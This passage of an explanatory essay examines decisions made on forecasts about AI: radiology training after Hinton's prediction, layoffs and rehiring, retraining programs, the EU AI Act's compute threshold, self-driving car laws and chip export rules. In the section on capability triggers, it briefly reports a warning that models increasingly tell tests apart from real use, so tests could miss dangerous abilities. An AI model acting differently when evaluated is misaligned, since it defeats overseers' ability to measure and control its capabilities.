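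The prediction has come partly true. About half of US radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. But most of the tools detect one kind of problem in one kind of image, and diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

Demand for radiologists has grown since Hinton's forecast. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI made scans cheaper and faster. The number of active radiologists has grown about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Hinton has since said he was speaking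 only about image analysis.

AI may still replace many radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks it already could. But Hinton's advice would have been bad for a student who entered medical school in 2016, because they would have finished training in about 2025, during a shortage of radiologists.

### Whether students listened

Forecasts like Hinton's worried students. Ridley's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* describes a March 2018 survey of 322 Canadian medical students. Radiology was the first choice of 70, but 84 would have ranked it first if they had ignored AI, a drop of one in six. A US survey found the same proportional drop. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* found that about half the students it surveyed were less likely to consider the specialty because of AI.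 *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a survey of 281 students, found a weaker effect. About 10% would change their choice of specialty because of AI, 57% would not, and the rest might.

Training places filled anyway, because radiology had more applicants than places. Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, found that competition for places rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton's speech. Radiology had its fewest applicants in 15 years in the spring of 2015, according to Shi (2015), in *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor*. That slump came before the speech, so the speech could not have caused it.

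The table combines figures from APDR, the association of US radiology program directors, with the 2026 results in AuntMinnie (2026).

| Year | Diagnostic radiology training places | Unfilled |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,099 | 10 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 35 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 0 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 30 |

Interest in radiology may be weakening now. APDR counted 15.5% fewer radiology applicants for 2026 than for 2023, while applicants to all specialties fell only about 2%. RT Medical suggests the economics of radiology and uncertainty about AI as possible reasons. In a 2026 survey of 401 Canadian students and trainee doctors, AI discouraged 33% of those drawn to radiology and encouraged 13%. Students who expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists were half as likely to be interested in the field, but students who never wanted to be radiologists may also find that forecast easier to believe.

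### What a cut in training does

Suppose a country trains 1,000 specialists a year and each works for 30 years, so it has 30,000 specialists. If it halves its intake for five years because it expects AI to take over, it will eventually have 2,500 fewer specialists, or 8%. If training takes five years, the gap opens in year five and reaches its full size in year ten, five years after intake returns to normal. A normal intake only replaces people who retire, so the gap remains until the missing specialists would have retired.

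| Years after the cut began | Specialists, if intake returns to 1,000 | Specialists, if intake rises to 1,500 for five years and then returns to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 27,500 | 27,500 |
| 15 | 27,500 | 30,000 |
| 35 | 27,500 | 30,000 |
| 40 | 30,000 | 32,500 |

Catching up quickly requires 50% more places, with teachers and hospitals to support them. With only 10% more places, catching up would take 25 years. The larger intake also produces a small surplus decades later, because the unusually small classes retire before the unusually large ones.

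The United States offered about 1,100 radiology training places a year when Hinton spoke. Halving that number from 2017 to 2021 would have left the country with about 2,750 fewer radiologists in 2026, in addition to the openings it already could not fill. Stopping training altogether, as he advised, would have left it with about 5,500 fewer.

A surplus of specialists also takes a long time to correct. If AI halved the need for specialists to 15,000, stopping all training would shrink the profession by only 1,000 a year, so the surplus would last 15 years. Stopping training five years earlier would prevent a third of the surplus. This is the best argument for Hinton's advice, and it would have been strong if his forecast of demand had been right.

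Training more radiologists takes a long time to improve staffing. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, US radiology training places rose 33% between 2010 and 2025. The number of practicing radiologists rose 12% between 2010 and 2022, but the population also grew, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5.

Staffing mistakes are quicker to correct in jobs that take less time to train for. Jones (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging technologists, who operate the scanners, than a region its size would normally have. The University of California, San Francisco, where Jones works, is training its own in 18 months at $15,000 each, so a hospital that misjudges its need for technologists can recover in about two years.

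### Jobs cut for what AI might do

Employers make similar decisions with much less public attention. Surveys disagree about how often, largely because they ask different people different things.

- Goldman Sachs asked its own bankers about their clients in the autumn of 2025. They thought 11% of the companies were cutting jobs because of AI, and 31% in technology, media and communications, according to Fortune (2025).
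- *Chief Executive* magazine asked company leaders directly, and a third had already cut jobs because of AI. But 53% planned to employ more people in 2026 (Allwork.Space's *1 in 3 Companies Have Already Cut Jobs Thanks to AI* (2026)).
- The consultancy Mercer asked about the future. Of the chief executives in its sample, 99% expected AI and automation to cause at least some reduction in staff within two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*. A company that expects to lose one post out of 50,000 would count.

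The most useful survey, by the Return on AI Institute, compares staff cuts made in anticipation of AI with cuts made because of AI already in use. It covered 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. About 60% had already cut staff in anticipation of AI, at least a fifth of them by a large amount, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were using. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first includes small cuts, but they suggest that employers are mostly acting on what they expect AI to be able to do.

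In a Duke University survey of about 750 chief financial officers, 44% planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026, which would come to roughly 502,000 jobs, according to Intelligibberish's *CFOs Plan 9x More AI Layoffs Than Last Year* (2026). That is about 0.3% of US employment. The headline's ninefold increase compares this estimate with the 55,000 layoffs that employers publicly blamed on AI in 2025, which is a much narrower count. John Graham, who directs the survey, said the productivity gains that executives see are "more of a wish than a realized fact" (Fortune, 2026).

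There is little sign so far that the job cuts raise returns. Angelo (2026) reports a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80% said they had reduced their workforce, but those companies earned no higher return on their AI spending than the others. The gains may still come later. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) linked AI layoffs to worse employee attitudes towards AI, and those attitudes were among the best predictors of whether AI made a firm more productive. But firms in trouble tend to have both layoffs and unhappy staff, so the layoffs may explain only part of the worse attitudes.

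Some of the job cuts attributed to AI have nothing to do with it. An executive who overhired in 2021 has an obvious reason to blame AI rather than their own hiring decisions.

### Cuts that companies reversed

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the cuts had gone too far and started rehiring, according to Human Cloud's *CX Talent Outpacing Broader Job Market...Why?*. The rehiring was small, though people often describe the episode as a failure. By late 2025 Klarna had about 2,900 employees, down from about 5,500 in 2022, mainly because it did not replace people who left.

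Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff's union took the case to the national workplace tribunal and argued that calls were rising. The bank reversed the decision in August and apologized. The bank also wound back an arrangement with an offshore contractor after an AI rollout, and hundreds of jobs disappeared without a formal layoff process, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). Unlike the bank's own staff, the contractor's workers had no union or tribunal, at least in Australia, to help them challenge the cuts, so a cut that is never reversed was not necessarily justified by the forecast.

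Companies can often shrink without laying anyone off. If 30% of a call center's staff leave each year, which is not unusual, a firm that stops hiring will lose about half of them in two years. If AI falls short of the forecast, the firm can start hiring again. The employer keeps most of the option value of waiting, but the harm from a wrong forecast falls instead on people who were hoping to be hired.

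### The jobs nobody filled

US employment data fit this pattern. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies labor markets, and RAISE US estimated in a November 2026 report that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from hires that companies never made.

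The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumed growth trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon extended the 1.9% yearly growth in white-collar employment from 2015 to 2019 through 2026 and found a gap of 3 million jobs, about 8%. On those figures, assuming 1.3% growth instead would halve the gap. Nobody can observe how fast white-collar employment would have grown without the pandemic or AI.

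The timing of the decline is a further reason to doubt that AI caused most of it. It began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have used AI to replace anyone. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (February 2026) attributed the decline to pandemic overhiring, streamlining and automation, including AI. Higher interest rates also hit technology companies in the same period.

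The evidence is stronger for young workers. A 2025 study of millions of Americans' payroll records by three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, even after allowing for events that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that graduates in computer science and related fields face a job market as hard as in a major recession. AI is the main suspected cause, but software companies were also hiring less for other reasons, and the data can't distinguish jobs that AI does now from jobs that managers expect it to do.

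If companies are wrong to stop hiring beginners, they will find out slowly, as in the training example. Beginners learn from routine work, and Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that nobody can safely delegate a task to a machine without knowing enough to spot its mistakes. A firm that hires no juniors for five years will be short of experienced staff in the 2030s. It may hope to recruit them from competitors, but that won't work if the competitors stopped hiring juniors too.

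### Call centers

Many forecasters expected AI to do the most damage first in call centers. Major US companies have cut thousands of domestic support jobs, but employment in the Philippine industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

AI may have helped the Philippine call center industry grow. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when software reduces language barriers. Some of the jobs US companies cut may therefore have moved abroad with AI's help. If so, retraining call center workers for other jobs would have made sense in the United States but not in the Philippines.

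### Whether retraining works

Governments can prepare for AI by retraining workers whose jobs look likely to disappear. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million Americans may need to move to new occupations, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Retraining all 11 million would cost $165 billion at the San Francisco program's cost of $15,000 per trainee.

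Earlier programs for displaced workers have a mixed record. The longest-running US example, Trade Adjustment Assistance, served people who lost their jobs to imports. A 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor found that participants still earned less than similar workers four years later, partly because they had spent much of that time in class. Benjamin Hyman (2018) compared workers whose applications happened to reach strict or lenient officials. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had faded by the end. In a large randomized trial of the main federal job programs, help from a counselor raised earnings within 30 months, but offering money for training did not.

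The best results come from *sectoral programs*, which train people for jobs that local employers are trying to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomized trials and found earnings gains of 12% to 34%. These programs screen applicants carefully, so the average laid-off clerk might gain less. Because they train people for existing vacancies, they don't need a forecast.

Training for forecast jobs has done worse. In 2009 Congress provided $500 million to train people for "green jobs" in renewable energy and efficiency. By mid-2011, 61% of the way through the grant period, the programs had placed 8,035 people in work, a tenth of their target, according to the Department of Labor's inspector general. Later placements added to the total, but the jobs had not arrived when planners had expected them.

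### Preparing before or after the losses

Suppose a retraining course costs $15,000, and a worker who waits to train until losing their job also misses out on $40,000 in wages. Training early costs $15,000 whether or not the job disappears, while waiting costs $55,000 but only if the job disappears. Early training is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of losing the job is above about 27%.

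That assumes the course leads to a job. If half the trainees prepare for work that never appears, and have to train again after losing their jobs, early training is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the current job is above 55%. A planner therefore needs to forecast both which jobs will disappear and which will grow, and an error about growth can cancel the benefit of correctly predicting the losses.

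If the forecast is too high, retraining people who keep their jobs wastes some money and time, but the country still has its bookkeepers and call center staff. Closing a training program does more harm, as it would have in radiology. If the forecast is too low, late retraining leaves people without wages for a year or two, and older workers may never return to their previous pay. For occupations with short training, waiting for clear signs of decline is usually reasonable. For those with long training, it is safer to keep training places open and warn applicants about the risk, which they can weigh for themselves.

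*Wage insurance* pays displaced workers part of the difference if their new job pays less than the old one. It requires no forecast, because it costs nothing if the losses never come. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers over 50, and Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that it got people back to work sooner and could pay for itself through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. But it does nothing for the graduates whom companies never hired, because they have no previous wage to insure.

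## What past rules show about legislating on a forecast

Laws are commitments too. If lawmakers forecast too much progress, their rule covers a technology that does not arrive, or that arrives in a different form. If they forecast too little, the technology arrives and no rule covers it. Unnecessary rules mostly burden companies, while gaps in the rules mostly harm the public.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why lawmakers find it hard to avoid both errors. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", as quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025). By the time a new technology's harm is clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance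 Proposals* (2026) adds the *pacing problem*, the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology.

Collingridge still thought that societies could control technology. His remedies, which Genus and Stirling describe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, include making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several technical options open. On this view, the ease of changing a rule matters as much as the accuracy of the forecast behind it.

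### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which have no single use and include the models behind chatbots. The Council and the Parliament added one later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, attributes the addition to the arrival of models such as ChatGPT during the negotiations. The draft had missed a major AI product, but lawmakers could add it easily because they were still negotiating, so their slowness accidentally gave them some of the option value of waiting.

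For the new chapter, lawmakers chose to identify the most powerful models by the computing used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The number of models above the compute threshold has grown quickly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found only one model that its developer had officially reported as above it by July 2024, plus perhaps a handful of others. Epoch AI later counted 33, and researchers have projected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce that projection to between 45 and 148.

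*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the compute threshold would have had to rise 32-fold between autumn 2023 and spring 2026 to stay as close to the leading models as it was at the start. Even a threshold of 10^26 operations, which Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* together with regular reviews, would have been too low by then.

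Whether the line should rise depends on its purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the line as those models improve. But if the concern is that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, that danger doesn't shrink when a stronger model appears. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the line.

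The threshold can also miss capable models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, belongs in the stricter category although its developer used only 10^24 operations to train it. The Commission could add it to that category by individual decision. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a leading model while staying under the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and giving it more computing power when it answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, a growing share of recent progress comes from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

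Training compute is still a useful proxy for capability, since models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks. But the evidence is partly circular, because when a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. Some models are therefore in its count of 33 because they score well.

The threshold should be easy to change, because the European Commission can do it by *delegated act*, without a new law. *Article 51* tells the Commission to amend the number when the state of the art requires it. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*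 (Bertuzzi, 2026), and in September the threshold remained 10^25.

The Act's dates changed instead. The high-risk rules depended on technical standards for how companies should comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In June 2026 the Parliament voted to postpone the rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026). The standards bodies published the first standard in October 2026.

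| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |

The late addition therefore took effect on time, while the rules that lawmakers had been working on since 2021 did not. The Commission can now inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

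The postponement hurt companies that had paid to be ready by August 2026, and job applicants must wait another 16 months for protection. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. A delay can correct a bad forecast of when standards will be ready, but it doesn't fix flaws in the rule itself.

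### Self-driving cars

US states began passing laws for self-driving cars long before the public could ride in one. Nevada passed the first in 2011. When California followed in September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would experience the cars within five years. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the general public near Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

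California told its motor vehicle department to write detailed rules for self-driving cars by January 2015. The department's first draft of the rules for public use, released in December 2015, would have required a steering wheel and a licensed driver in every car, which would have excluded the small pods Google was testing. Later drafts dropped the requirement, and the final rules for cars without drivers took effect in April 2018. The delay had little effect because the cars weren't ready either.

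Britain's forecast failed more completely, with even less harm. In 2017 the government wanted fully driverless cars on the road by 2021, and in 2018 Parliament made insurers responsible for crashes caused by automated cars on an official list, but the list stayed empty. In 2024 Parliament passed a fuller law with a new system for authorizing vehicles. The 2018 rules had gone unused for years, but a rule that permits something does very little harm if nobody does it.

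Older rules written without self-driving cars in mind were a bigger obstacle to unusual designs. Federal safety standards assumed a human driver, and a manufacturer could get exemptions for only 2,500 vehicles a year. The House of Representatives voted in 2017 to raise the limit in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never passed the bill. General Motors shelved a car with no steering wheel in 2024 and gave regulatory uncertainty as one reason.

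California also made each company's permits revocable from the start. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Three weeks later the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and it didn't need a new law or forecast to do so.

### Chip export rules

Even when an agency can change a rule quickly, companies can take advantage of a gap before the agency closes it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections. The department closed the gap a year later, but the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of the chips Nvidia had made for China.

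In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It rested on a forecast that access to large numbers of advanced chips would decide who could build the most powerful AI. The rule let 18 close allies buy freely and continued to bar sales to countries such as China. Most other countries received a basic quota equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, although companies that met security conditions could get more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 site alone has about six times as much computing power as that quota.

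On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, calling it burdensome and harmful to relations with the countries in the middle group. Withdrawing the rule caused little disruption because the main duties had not begun. The reversal provides little evidence about whether the forecast was right, since a new administration with different priorities made it before anyone could test the forecast.

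Chinese companies meanwhile rented Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, so they did not have to import them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this remote access entirely.

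The withdrawn rule would have limited how many chips many of those data centers could buy. The new rule, which came 18 months later, is narrower and targets something companies were visibly doing. Officials knew more by then, but they can't take back the models that Chinese companies trained in the meantime.

### Rules designed to be corrected

The simplest way for lawmakers to prepare in case a forecast is wrong is to give the rule an expiry date. Utah's 2024 AI law, which made some businesses tell customers when they were dealing with AI, was due to lapse in May 2025, so legislators had to revisit it within a year. They narrowed the disclosure duty and extended the law to July 2027. But an expiry date also gives opponents a new chance to end a useful rule, and companies can't plan far beyond it.

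A review clause requires officials to study a rule without ending it, but setting the review date still requires a forecast of when the technology will arrive. In 2017 Germany allowed cars that could drive themselves while a driver stood ready to take over, and it required an evaluation after the end of 2019. The first such system, from Mercedes-Benz, was approved in December 2021, so the evaluation was due about two years before there was a car to study. Starting the review after the first thousand sales would have avoided this.

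A threshold can also adjust automatically. The diffusion rule restricted the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful private models, but exempted models weaker than the best one anybody could download. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. That makes more sense for protecting an American lead than for preventing a dangerous use, because a private model doesn't become safer when someone publishes a stronger one.

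AI companies have made commitments that depend on measured capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter limits on release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not have to predict when this would happen.

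Such a trigger works only if the measurement is reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. A companion study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, proposes combining several benchmarks into a single measure of capability, which would be harder to distort than one test but would still need updating. Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should use automatic "trip wires". AI passed professional exams and other milestones without prompting a dramatic change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant. Sarma and colleagues would use the indicators to prompt a reassessment, without fixing the response in advance.

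### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah loosened a rule without forecasting how good AI will become. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The table adds a calculation of how high the AI's true error rate could be, at 95% confidence, if physicians had found no errors by the end of each stage.

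| Patients | What physicians do | Highest plausible error rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approve every prescription | About 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Review decisions afterward | About 0.6% |
| 501 onward | Check a weekly sample | Falls slowly as the sample grows |

The stages depend on the number of patients, so a slow start keeps the strict checks in place for longer. The evidence also grows with the number of people at risk. With 10,000 patients, a 3% error rate would mean 300 mistakes, compared with 60 at 0.6%. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but a drug that can kill would need many more patients at each stage.

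The count doesn't measure quality, so regulators still have to act on what the physicians find. The early record also applies only to the AI that produced it, so if the company replaces its model after patient 500, the safest rule would restart the count. Large-load tariffs work on a similar principle to the count, since a utility that relies on signed contracts has less need to guess which data centers will open.

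### Acting early or waiting

People who favor early rules stress that some harms spread or cannot be undone. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the costs of early intervention tend to add up steadily, while the costs of delay can multiply as one failure sets off others, so waiting can cost orders of magnitude more. Lawmaking also lags behind technology (the pacing problem), which adds years to any delay, and the entrenched interests Collingridge described make the eventual rule harder to pass.

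Others worry that early rules will aim at the wrong target, and Raposo thinks the EU's already do. Sarma and colleagues list other harms of premature rules, such as barriers to open-source development and compliance costs that favor large companies over start-ups. A $1 million compliance bill is 10% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million, but 0.001% for one with sales of $100 billion. These losses are hard to weigh because nobody can count the products that companies never tried to build.

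A simple calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a rule costs companies $1 billion a year and prevents $10 billion a year in harm if a technology proves dangerous. Lawmakers will soon know whether the technology is dangerous, but they need three years to pass or repeal a law. If it is dangerous, having the rule in place saves a net $27 billion over those three years. If it is harmless, the rule wastes $3 billion. Acting early is therefore worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 10%.

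| What happens to an unnecessary rule | Chance of danger that justifies acting early |
|---|---|
| It expires after one year | 4% |
| Lawmakers repeal it after three years | 10% |
| It stays in force for 20 years | 43% |

Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the rule because one of them doesn't believe governments repeal bad laws. The calculation also assumes that the rule works. A poorly targeted rule that prevents only a tenth of the harm saves no more than it costs, so acting early is never worthwhile.

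Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting can leave society exposed. *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses the record of the past forty years to answer the bleakest version of Collingridge's argument. Many new technologies did harm in familiar ways, such as by emitting known pollutants, so regulators could understand the risk without understanding the whole technology. Controls on car exhaust came only after cities had filled with dirty cars, but they still worked because the damage was mostly reversible.

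The article finds that risk is harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined, or when the harm depends on how people respond to it. General-purpose AI has both features and a prescribing tool for acne has neither, which is one reason to expect narrow rules for narrow uses to succeed more often than a single rule for all AI. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) suggests that governments could also try to predict what different rules would lead to, but the forecasting record gives little reason to rely on such predictions alone.

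### What would have happened without the rule

Case histories can't settle whether past rules were justified, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the good safety record of nuclear power to backup systems, training and a small number of competent operators. Someone who thinks reactors were never very dangerous could cite the same record as proof that the precautions were excessive. Utilities' accounts show the rising cost of reactors, but nobody can count the accidents that some of that spending may have prevented.

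Comparing places helps a little in judging what rules do. Waymo opened to the general public in Arizona, which had few rules for driverless cars, almost four years before it did so in San Francisco. California's permits may explain the gap, but so may Phoenix's wide streets and dry weather, which would have attracted a cautious company under any rules.

The effects of the EU threshold are similarly hard to measure. If developers were keeping models just under 10^25 operations to avoid the duties, researchers might find an unusual number of models slightly below the line. But developers often don't publish their training compute, and estimates based on benchmark scores are too rough to show such a cluster. Models that companies decided not to release in Europe are even harder to count.

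The postponed dates may eventually provide better evidence. The EU's high-risk rules will apply to hiring software from December 2027 and to high-risk AI inside regulated products eight months later. Researchers who start recording complaints, prices and product withdrawals in both groups now could compare the groups before and after each date. The comparison would be imperfect, because companies can prepare for the dates.
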